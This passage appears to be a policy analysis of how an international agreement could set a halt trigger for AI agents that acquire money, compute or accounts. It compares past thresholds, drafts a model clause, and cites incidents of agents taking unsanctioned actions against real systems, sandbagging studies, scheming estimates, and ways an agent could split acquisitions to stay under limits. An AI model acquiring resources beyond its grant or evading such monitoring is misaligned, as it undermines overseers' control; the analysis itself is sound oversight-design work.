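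For the same reason, failing the test is weaker evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose 90% of harmless models fail the identity check. If a model must be able to pass it to do harm, perhaps only 5% of dangerous models fail. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.9, which divides the odds of danger by 18. But if owners' accounts let many models do harm without this ability, half of the dangerous ones might fail. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.9, and a failure reduces the odds by less than half.

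The test can also overstate a model's real-world ability. A model might learn to fool AISI's simple check while banks introduce stricter ones, so its score would rise even though it was no closer to passing the banks' checks. A capability trigger based on such a test would then cause a false alarm.

UK AISI has evidence that owners were already lowering the financial barrier for their agents in 2025. It classified more than 1,000 public tools, published between December 2024 and July 2025, that connect AI models to financial services. New tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions rather than just read data, with the sharpest increase in the last month of that period. An evaluator could allow for this by running each test twice, once with the model starting from nothing and once with the accounts and money that its users would typically provide.

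### Rates nobody knows

Nobody knows the real values of the three rates in the million-agent example, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on them. For the trigger that excludes grants, that share was 3.8%. It would be about 29% if there were ten times as many dangerous agents, or a tenth as many ordinary agents breaking the rules, and 80% if both were true. With a tenth as many dangerous agents and ten times as many ordinary agents breaking the rules, it would be 0.04%. A single product fault could change these rates. Michael and Roesner found that Claude sometimes created an email draft without the approval its user had asked for. If a similar fault affected one ordinary agent in 200 and inspectors counted it, there would be about 5,000 extra false alarms.

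Incident counts don't give a usable rate for ordinary agents either. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times on several models in 2026, with internet access and some safety filters off. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases of unauthorised access to real systems in about 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million.

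The two figures differ by a factor of about ten million, mostly because they count different things. Anthropic's first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of its transcripts, so in most of the others Claude probably had no real system to reach. An earlier Anthropic search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000. None of these figures gives the rate in ordinary commercial use, which is what a drafter needs.

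The rate for dangerous agents is even harder to estimate, because there is no confirmed group of them to observe. Researchers can make stand-ins by instructing or training a model to misbehave. UK AISI has done this for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, and found that models trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to catch than models simply told to underperform. The estimated rate therefore depends on how researchers make the stand-ins, and an agent that became dangerous on its own might resemble neither kind.

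Most published estimates of the prevalence of dangerous AIs are personal judgements. In *How will we update about scheming?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the chance at about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming, meaning that they seek power and plot against their makers. His estimate is about a kind of model, whereas the invented figure of one in 10,000 was a share of individual agents. Starting from 25%, even the weak likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise the probability to about 45%. Two governments could agree on everything an agent did and still reach opposite conclusions about a halt because they started from different probabilities.

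### From one agent to a class of training runs

A halt stops the training of future models, usually at many companies, while an alarm concerns one agent. Agents that run the same model share its weights, so one agent's behavior is some evidence about the others. That evidence may be very weak, and its strength depends on how many copies are running.

Suppose a safe model has a million copies at work, and each has a 0.05% chance per year of acquiring something outside its grant. About 500 such events should then occur each year. At least one is almost certain whether or not the model is safe, so a report that one copy did it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. In a test of ten copies, a safe model would produce such an event only about 0.5% of the time, so the same act could have a likelihood ratio of up to 200.

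When many copies of a model are running, the evidence about the model is therefore the rate of such events. If a safe model should produce 500 events, a count of 1,000 would be far outside random variation, which is roughly 22 either way if the events are independent. Often they won't be independent. For example, one faulty update could cause hundreds of events in a day, so inspectors would have to count events with a common cause as one.

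Rates of unsanctioned action also differ a lot between models on the same task. In UK AISI's test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of the other 79 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A later model can also be worse than its predecessors from the same company, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found when comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

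In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. This is much better evidence about frontier training in general than the original runs, whose nine-to-one split would, taken alone, suggest a problem with one model. AISI took nearly three months to publish the incident after discovering it, so a halt that waited for this kind of evidence would need interim limits on the model that caused the alarm.

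## How other thresholds fared when normal activity grew

Regulators have set thresholds before without knowing how fast ordinary activity would grow. US banks must report cash transactions above an amount unchanged since 1972. The US government also restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, and repeatedly raised that limit as computers improved. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote thresholds for autonomous AI models, and both companies dropped resource acquisition from those thresholds in their first major revision.

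### Cash transactions above $10,000

The Bank Secrecy Act, a US law against money laundering, requires banks, casinos and similar businesses to report large cash transactions. Congress asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators and left the details, including the amount, to the Treasury, which set the threshold at $10,000 a day in a 1972 regulation.

According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the $10,000 reporting threshold would have reached about $72,880 by 2023 if it had kept up with inflation since 1972. The threshold stayed the same, so inflation made the rule about seven times stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it.

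The number of reports rose from 12.9 million in 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably explains some of this, but the government also extended the rule to more kinds of business, and banks' software got better at adding up a customer's smaller transactions. The move from cash to cards reduced the number of reports.

Businesses filed about 167 million of these reports between 2014 and 2023, and in that time law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the main government database. When GAO added several agencies' internal systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the 167 million during 2023. These figures are imprecise because an investigator can download 5,000 reports without reading them, or read a summary without opening the report.

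The main argument for raising the threshold is cost. GAO used Treasury estimates to calculate that a report costs about $3.40 to file, while some banks estimate $10 to $81. The 2023 reports therefore cost about $71 million by the Treasury's estimates and up to $1.7 billion by the banks' estimates. A $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65% of those reports, and a threshold adjusted for inflation would have eliminated at least 90%. Banks must also file suspicious-activity reports on transactions that look suspicious, and 64% of agencies said they could have used these instead with similar efficiency.

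Most agencies still want to keep the $10,000 threshold, and 76% said raising it would make it harder to fight crime. They use the reports mainly to look up people they already suspect, so a report nobody has opened may still be useful. The threshold also leads criminals to split up their deposits, which is itself a crime. Banks report such splitting more than 900,000 times a year. The IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) counts an average of 866,178 searches of cash reports a year by its investigators. But far more of their cases start from a suspicious activity report than from a cash report (89% against 9%).

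The Treasury can change the reporting threshold by regulation, but it has been slow to review it. Congress told it to report on the threshold by January 2022, but it had not done so by July 2024. It later agreed with GAO that it should reduce the number of unused reports, and it discussed the rule with banks and investigators in August 2025, according to America's Credit Unions' *Follow-Up to Currency Transaction Report (CTR) and Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Roundtable* (2025). A bill described in Congress.wiki's *Streamline Act* would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation every five years. In February 2026, the IRS still listed the national threshold as $10,000. For some businesses near the Mexican border, the Treasury cut the threshold to $200 and then raised it to $1,000 after a legal challenge, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

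A rule that produces this many unused reports can last for fifty years because each report takes little effort and nobody has to stop anything when one arrives. A halt trigger with the same record would be useless. The cash rule is a better model for a duty to report what agents acquire, with the reports kept for investigators to search later.

The rule's exemptions are also a reason for caution about excluding granted resources from a trigger. Banks may exempt some regular business customers, but representatives of large banks told GAO that they seldom do, because proving a customer qualifies takes more time and carries more risk than filing the report. AI companies would have the opposite incentive and would claim every exemption they could, because a false alarm could stop their training.

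### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s, US companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) notes that this measure indicates a computer's raw power, not how well it does any given job.

| Date | Speed above which exports needed a licence |
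|---|---|
| Late 1990s | 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The first and third figures come from The Register (2001), the second from GAO, and the last from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit rose 95-fold in a few years. Chip speed was then doubling about every 18 months to two years, so faster chips alone can't explain the limit's nearly sevenfold rise in the 17 months to January 2002.

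The President could raise the limit but had to send Congress a report explaining why. The usual explanation was that buyers could get similar computers elsewhere, so the controls would cost American companies sales without stopping anyone from getting such computers. Officials also cited clustering, in which a buyer links many small computers to get the power of a large one.

GAO criticised this reasoning repeatedly. An earlier relaxation, in 1996, relied on a Stanford University study that said exports of fast computers couldn't be controlled. GAO found that the study lacked evidence for this claim and didn't examine what countries of concern could do with the computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made a similar complaint about the January 2001 increase. The President's report noted that clustering would spread computing power, but didn't cover all the military uses of computers at the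 new limit or assess their effect on national security.

The 2002 increase also relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. IT World Canada reported that the government expected machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to flood the market early that year. GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a machine. GAO called the decision "analytically weak", partly because the computer industry, which stood to gain from a higher limit, had supplied inadequate information.

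Officials had treated whether a control still worked and whether the controlled item was still dangerous as the same question. Wide availability is a good reason to think that a control no longer works, but a fast computer is just as useful for designing weapons when ten countries sell it. For AI agents, the equivalent mistake would be to argue that wallets can't be a warning sign because millions of agents have them. When wallets are common, having one is weaker evidence that an agent is dangerous, but that doesn't reduce the harm a dangerous agent could do with one.

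GAO was criticising the quality of the reasoning, which doesn't show whether the exports did any damage. Keeping the limit at 2,000 MTOPS would also have been a mistake, because ordinary office machines would soon have needed licences. The unit itself went out of date, and by 2006 the government was using Weighted TeraFLOPS instead. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) found that the official justification still didn't meet all the requirements Congress had set.

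### Anthropic's replication threshold

For about a year, Anthropic had a halt trigger that included resource acquisition. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) committed the company to pause training if a model reached a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. A model could reach the next level by showing early signs of autonomous replication.

Anthropic planned to test whether a model could accumulate resources, "e.g. through fraud", and survive in the real world while avoiding shutdown. The test tasks would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it would meet the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

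Three of the five sample tasks involved stealing access keys or hacking into a paid service. Although the test was about accumulating resources, the testers would supply a cloud account with money already in it for tasks that needed one, because they weren't testing whether the model could get past checks meant to keep bots out.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of the same two-to-eight-hour length. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster work on safeguards, but not automatically to stricter ones. Anthropic explained that it had included the original threshold as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought replication at that level called for the stricter safeguards.

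That is a reasonable explanation for a threshold written so early. Anthropic released its first computer-use product a week after the change. It didn't connect the two, and the reason it gave was how dangerous the abilities are, not how common they had become. Still, Anthropic removed the threshold closest to agents using other people's software just before it began selling such agents, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

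The 2024 policy also added a threshold for AI research. A model would meet it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically speeding up progress. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not meet the version then in force, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a far higher bar for replacing researchers than the 2024 policy did. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

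The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a fair argument against voluntary pauses, but an international agreement would bind the competitors too. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong safety measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment, argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. It also warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

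The 2026 policy has no threshold for replication or for acquiring resources, but one of its new thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", along with some capacity for acting autonomously and deceptively. This threshold depends partly on how much people have already given a model, whereas the 2023 policy considered whether a model could get hold of resources. A trigger that excludes what people have granted a model would ignore this access, which Anthropic counts as part of the danger.

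Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. The company published five versions between February and July 2026. Some revisions added checks, including one in April that gave the trust power to approve outside reviewers. All the revisions appear in a public log, which the Treasury and the White House did not provide for their own changes during much of the history above.

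### OpenAI's framework and its 2021 baseline

OpenAI made a similar change six months after Anthropic. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits the former "Model Autonomy" category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies but which have no thresholds of their own. The framework's definition of autonomous replication includes the ability to "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations".

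OpenAI's reason was that nobody had yet described the threat well enough. It tracks a risk only if the risk has a plausible route to severe harm and tests can measure it. The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication. Both have a point. A halt needs a threshold that somebody can test, but a threat can be large even when it is unclear. The case for waiting has also weakened since April 2025, because open models can now complete the whole replication process in simplified tests.

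The framework is more useful to a drafter for its dates, because OpenAI measures some risks against the tools of 2021. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI also uses the year in a general test for tracked categories, which is whether someone could already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021").

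This baseline is fully fixed. Suppose that by 2027 every free chatbot can explain a dangerous laboratory step. A new model that explains it would add nothing relative to a moving baseline, but would still count as dangerous relative to the 2021 baseline. The availability argument used to raise the computer export limit therefore has no effect on whether a model crosses the threshold.

Other thresholds have later dates or none:

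| Risk | Compared with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons (High) | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (High) | What its own researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (Critical) | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | No date |
| Anthropic, new biological and chemical weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to a halt trigger with a baseline from a specific year. A model can meet it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

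Even when a threshold specifies a baseline date, testers have to reconstruct the conditions of that time, which gets harder as people forget how they worked without AI and as search engines build AI in. The wording can also be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic defined its research threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers couldn't tell whether this meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher, and Anthropic had to explain in April that it meant progress. By July Anthropic had replaced the dates with a comparison to the fastest extended progress seen without significant help from AI.

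OpenAI's threshold keeps its 2021 baseline, but what OpenAI must do after crossing it can change in response to other developers. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what happened, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out one kind of influence from competitors by excluding other companies' language models from its baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". An agreement that fixes the baseline for its trigger should therefore also fix the consequences of reaching the trigger, or the parties could weaken the agreement without changing the threshold.

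### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The cash reporting rule doesn't affect inflation, because no bank can raise prices across the economy to avoid filing reports. Computer makers made chips faster to sell computers, though they also benefited from the higher export limit. An AI developer has much more control over what counts as normal for agents, since it can change a default setting for millions of users in a day.

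Suppose an agreement set its threshold at ten times the average amount of money that people grant an agent, and that all agents start with equal grants. If a developer runs a share s of all agents and multiplies their grants by g, the average rises by a factor of

1 + s(g − 1)

If a developer with 40% of agents raised its customers' grants tenfold, the average, and so the threshold, would be 4.6 times as high. The developer could do this without cheating, and customers might like the larger grants. Competitors would have little reason to complain, because the threshold would rise for them too. Unlike the computer industry, which could only supply favourable forecasts, AI companies could bring about the growth they forecast.

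A halt trigger could also go out of date much faster than the cash threshold did. US prices rose by about 4% a year between 1972 and 2023, so the cash threshold took half a century to become seven times too strict. If grants to agents doubled every year, a fixed dollar limit would be equally out of date in less than three years. A cash rule can still more or less work when the Treasury is years late in reviewing it, but the parties to a halt agreement could not wait that long to review their limit.

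Criminals keep cash deposits below $10,000 to avoid being reported, and an agent that wants to avoid attention can likewise keep each acquisition just under a public limit. Splitting deposits often exposes criminals because a bank can see them all, but an agent might spread its accounts across many companies, each of which would see at most one. Export controls had the same problem, since a limit on each machine did little to stop a buyer who could link enough small ones together.

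Who can revise a threshold may matter as much as whether its baseline is fixed or moving. The cash threshold became outdated because the Treasury could leave it unchanged with little consequence for itself. Presidents could raise the export limit on a weak justification, and GAO could criticise them only afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own thresholds, including the dated ones, when a model gets close. The companies best placed to know when a threshold for agents is out of date are also the ones whose training it would halt, so they should supply evidence for a revision but not decide on it.

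## Choosing the baseline and writing the trigger

A drafter who wants to replace "unduly" in the Beijing red line can choose from five baselines. The table applies each one to the two cases that showed how the word's meanings differ: an agent renting a thousand servers with permission, and an agent opening a free email account without being asked.

| Baseline | Example of a trigger | Thousand servers | Email account |
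|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Over $1,000 in a month | Caught | Missed |
| Practice of a fixed date | More than companies commonly allowed in December 2026 | Caught | Depends on what the record for that date covers |
| Moving baseline | Over ten times the current typical limit | Caught, until such budgets are typical | Missed |
| Moving baseline under a fixed ceiling | The same, but never above $10,000 | Caught | Missed |
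| No amount, only acquisition outside a grant | Anything the owner didn't grant | Missed | Caught |

### The five options

A fixed amount is the easiest baseline to check, and no company can move it by changing a product, but it goes out of date. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this limit is static, while the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. About 30 models were above the limit in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give a median forecast of 165 for the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

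A fixed amount can also become too loose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that better algorithms reduce the computation a capable model needs, so a dangerous model may eventually fit under a fixed compute limit. Dollar limits on agents have a similar problem, because $1,000 buys twice as much computing power if the price halves. The same limit could therefore cause more false alarms and miss more dangerous agents in the same year.

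A baseline set by common practice on a fixed date can cover kinds of access, such as sending money onward or opening accounts, as well as amounts. As with OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons, nobody can argue that a resource has become harmless because everyone now has it. But somebody has to record the practice at the time, product by product. Otherwise, a party that signed in 2027 would struggle to work out in 2032 what a typical coding agent could access in 2026. This baseline also goes out of date about as fast as a fixed amount.

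A moving baseline keeps the number of alarms manageable. Kumar and Manning also looked at a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The fixed EU limit would catch roughly 48 new models in 2028, judging by the difference between their medians for 2027 and 2028. They don't conclude that the moving rule is better, because they say that depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of computation or from its position relative to the frontier.

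Adding a fixed ceiling limits how far the baseline can move. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a single agent and its user. The user fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have under that authorization. The agent's active permissions P can shrink at any time and can grow if specified evidence supports it, but a monitor allows only what is in both P and B. Evidence from the agent's own work, such as tests passed, can affect how much of B is active, but it can't raise B, because the agent would then be helping to justify an increase in its own authority.

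Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly bounds what each one could do. An international agency wouldn't come close to meeting those conditions. It could still copy the arrangement by letting the threshold move with ordinary practice below a ceiling that only the parties can change. Once practice reaches the ceiling, however, the parties have a fixed amount again, with all its problems.

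The remaining option sets no threshold amount and counts only what an agent acquires outside a grant. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. According to Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?*, one aim was to cover chemicals not yet developed. A trigger based on grants would likewise cover new kinds of resource without anyone having to update a number.

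The convention also requires the "types and quantities" of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. A trigger based only on grants has no such check on quantity, so an owner could grant an agent anything. A dangerous agent with generous grants may seldom need to go outside them, which is why so many went undetected in the likelihood-ratio calculation.

The strongest trigger probably combines the grant test, which detects the email account, with a moving baseline under a ceiling, which detects the thousand servers by their number.

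### A worked example of drift

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the typical agent has a monthly limit of $100, which doubles every year, and the trigger is always ten times the typical limit. The trigger starts at $1,000 and is $1,000 × 2ᵗ after t years, so it passes $10,000 after about 3.3 years.

Suppose also that agents' limits follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), that one agent in 1,000 has more than ten times the typical limit, and that this spread doesn't change.

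| Years passed | Typical limit | Moving trigger | With a $10,000 ceiling | Agents above a fixed $1,000 | Agents above the trigger with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | $200 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | $400 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | $800 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 4 | $1,600 | $16,000 | $10,000 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | $3,200 | $32,000 | $10,000 | 94% | 6.3% |

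After five years the moving trigger has reached $32,000 without a vote. A $10,000 ceiling would stop the rise in the fourth year. By then most agents exceed the fixed trigger, so it has become useless. The ceiling delays this problem by about three years but doesn't remove it, as the last column shows. By the fifth year, 6.3% of agents exceed the ceiling, and the parties have to decide openly whether that is acceptable.

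### For and against indexing

The main argument for indexing is that an outdated limit causes constant false alarms. With a million agents, the fixed trigger would flag 1,000 at the start and about 380,000 three years later. Users who face too many permission prompts stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. But Hyrax reports that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently still read less frequent, more important requests. Governments would probably also stop reading constant alarms but still read rarer, more important ones.

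*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes this approach to training computation. It describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

Repeated false alarms would also give a country a reason to leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. A government whose companies kept having to stop training because of ordinary office software could make that case fairly easily.

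The most serious objection is that common use is not evidence of safety. Supporters of indexing can fairly reply that a common acquisition is weak evidence about an agent, but being common doesn't reduce the harm it makes possible, as with exported computers. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, $32,000 buys about 1.2 × 10²² operations, enough for a training run that Scher and colleagues would want to monitor. The $10,000 ceiling buys about a third as much. The best reason for having a ceiling is that it limits what an agent could do with an acquisition, while the moving part of the trigger can follow how much the acquisition shows about the agent.

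Developers could also raise the norm by shipping more permissive products. Using the median instead of the average makes this harder. In the earlier case, where a developer raised limits tenfold for 40% of agents, the average rose 4.6-fold, but with the spread in this example the median would only double. That is still a large change, and a developer with most of the market could move the median almost as far as it liked, so the ceiling is needed here too.

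A company may loosen a default without trying to raise the norm. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it cited its safety tests and reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Both reasons may be sincere. But the company chose the tests and stood to gain from the result, so the parties shouldn't use evidence like this to raise a ceiling until someone else has replicated it.

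Norms also differ between countries. Suppose the typical limit is $100 in one country and $1,000 in another. A shared average would let the second country loosen the threshold for the first. Using the lower figure would let the first country trigger inquiries into the second country's ordinary agents, possibly on purpose. Separate national norms avoid both problems, but the same purchase could lead to an inquiry in one country and not in the other, and companies might move their agents to the country with the higher limit. Separate norms under a common ceiling are probably the least bad arrangement, because the ceiling limits how much companies gain by moving.

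National norms would also need outside checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI both relied on companies' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical way to verify them. If an agreement also accepted national figures for agents without verification, its parties would have to trust governments as well as companies.

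### A model clause

The following clause is a hypothetical example with placeholder numbers. "The Agency" is an inspectorate that the agreement would set up.

1. An AI agent gains a resource when it obtains money, computing power, an account, a credential or access to a system that it did not have before. Agents that share a task or pass resources to one another count as one agent.
2. A grant covers a gain only if the holder of the resource (or, for a new account, the agent's owner) recorded its purpose, limit and end date before the agent used it. The limit must fit the purpose. No agent may issue or widen a grant. A developer's grant to its own model counts only if the Agency received the record first.
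3. The Agency shall open an inquiry when an agent makes a gain that no grant covers, or when the money it gains or spends in any 30 days exceeds ten times the norm. The norm is the median monthly limit for that class of product in that country.
4. No grant covers more than $10,000, or more than 3 × 10²¹ operations of computing power, in any 30 days, unless the owner registered the use with the Agency beforehand.
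5. The Parties shall stop further training of the agent's model, and of models built from it, if the Agency finds that no grant covered the gain, that no exception applies, and that either (a) the agent hid the gain or resisted giving it up, or (b) its model repeats the act in more than 5% of recreated runs. The halt ends when the Agency confirms that the developer has corrected the cause.
6. The exceptions are a gain in a sealed test that affected nothing outside it, a gain that a person specifically ordered, a temporary login token that a service issues automatically during a granted task, and a gain that the agent reported at once and gave up unused.

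**The resource.** Paragraph 1 lists accounts and access as well as money because an agent can gain a great deal without spending anything. It counts cooperating agents together because a hundred agents could otherwise gain $9,000 each for the same project and stay under the ceiling. Long chains of agents are also risky in themselves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that as a task passes from agent to agent, small departures from the original intent can spread quickly, because each agent may carry out any instruction that doesn't break an explicit rule.

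Paragraph 2 relies on the account holder's permission, not the website's, so that Amazon couldn't cause an inquiry by changing its terms. The record it requires resembles one in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under that document, an agent's scope should include permitted tools, a maximum cost and a time after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. In one example, an agent booking a business trip gets a $4,000 budget and 24 hours. The document also prohibits agents from acquiring resources without explicit authorisation and holds any sub-agents to the same scope.

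OpenAI says that its released models don't yet fully follow this document. It also revises the text, most recently on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). An agreement should therefore copy any wording it uses, because a reference to the latest version would let one company change the treaty's terms.

An end date only partly solves the problem of old grants. Zhang and Zhang point out that a grant can become unsuitable when the agent gets a new tool, a new model or new stored instructions. This can happen even if the agent stays the same, for example when a coding agent moves from testing a program to releasing it to customers. They would suspend a grant after any change that the user hadn't approved in advance. That is a good rule for a product, but the Agency couldn't monitor all these changes, so the clause uses a date.

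Paragraph 3 leads only to an inquiry, because a single act by one of a million copies is weak evidence about the model they share. The Agency should set the norm at the start of each quarter so that companies know the threshold in advance. Kumar and Manning suggest a similar rule for training runs, with three-month periods. The Agency should hold one inquiry for cases with a common cause.

Paragraph 4 limits computing power separately because, as prices fall, an agent could buy more of it without exceeding the ceiling on money. Registration is necessary because some legitimate agents handle far more than $10,000, such as those that trade shares or buy stock for a supermarket. The Agency should register such a use only if someone other than the agent can freeze the money.

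The halt conditions in paragraph 5 are meant to separate power-seeking from clumsiness. An ordinary agent may open an account by mistake, but it has less reason to hide it. The 5% figure accounts for models that misbehave repeatedly without hiding anything. If a developer withholds the records needed to check the conditions, the Agency must be able to assume they were met. Otherwise, developers would withhold the records to avoid a halt.

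**The exceptions.** The most important word in paragraph 6 is "specifically". Setting a $20,000 budget counts as ordering a particular gain, but telling an agent to "do whatever you need to" doesn't. This exception also prevents sabotage, because without it a competitor could halt a company's training by giving the company's agent too much money. A criminal who orders an agent to steal passwords won't cause a halt either. That seems right, because the trigger is about power-seeking and the police can deal with the criminal.

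Under this clause, the agent with a thousand servers at $4 per server per hour would exceed the spending ceiling in two and a half hours. Its owner would have needed to register the project or order that particular expense. The email account nobody asked for would lead to an inquiry but not a halt, unless the agent hid it or the model kept doing the same thing.

### Revising the ceiling

The Agency would recalculate the norm every quarter without a vote. Changing the ceiling, the multiple of ten or the exceptions should be harder. Any party or the Agency could propose a change. Companies could send evidence to either but couldn't propose changes themselves.

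A proposal to raise the ceiling would need evidence other than common use:

- The Agency has tested the strongest available models with resources up to the proposed ceiling, including in recreated versions of past incidents.
- Audited logs show how often agents near the current ceiling made gains outside their grants. To support a rate below one in 10,000, the logs would have to cover about 30,000 independent agent-months without a case.
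- Owners and payment companies have shown in unannounced drills that they can freeze an agent's resources.
- The Agency has calculated what the higher amount would buy, including computing power, at current prices.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar requirement for computing limits. An international technical body would test models trained under the agreement to see whether the thresholds need to change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends using tests to adjust a threshold, but argues against using them as the threshold itself because they can't cover every risk.

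The notice period has to be short enough that the change isn't out of date when it takes effect. Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can propose a technical change. The head of the convention's implementing body has 60 days to evaluate it, and the executive council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The parties then have another 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after notification. The process can take about a year, and the norm in the worked example would double in that time. The parties have also used the process sparingly. China Daily quotes the head of the implementing body as saying that the changes of November 2019 were the first to the convention's list of chemicals, 22 years after it took effect.

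The EU is quicker because its Commission can update the AI Act's computation threshold without full parliamentary approval. Countries that distrust each other are unlikely to give an agency that much freedom, but they could accept shorter deadlines. With 30 days for evaluation, 60 for objections and 30 before the change takes effect, a revision would take 120 days. A norm that doubles every year would grow by about 26% in that time.

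If the parties can't agree, the existing ceiling should stay in force. Scher and colleagues have the same rule for their governing council, where any member can block a change. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead sends a disputed technical change to the next conference of all parties. Keeping the old ceiling favours whichever country wants a stricter limit, and that country may block every increase while others grow impatient. But letting the ceiling lapse whenever talks failed would be worse, because a country that wanted no limit would only have to stall. Registration relieves some of the pressure, since legitimate users can exceed the ceiling while the parties argue.

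Lowering the ceiling should be faster. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change computing thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Because every council member has a veto, one country could restore the looser limit after a month. A better rule might let a majority renew an emergency reduction for up to a year but require consensus to make it permanent.

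The first scheduled review should also come early. Scher and colleagues plan a conference every three years. In the worked example, the first would fall about four months before the ceiling binds, which leaves just enough time for the 120-day procedure but too little for one that takes a year. A review after two years would be safer.

### How the clause could fail

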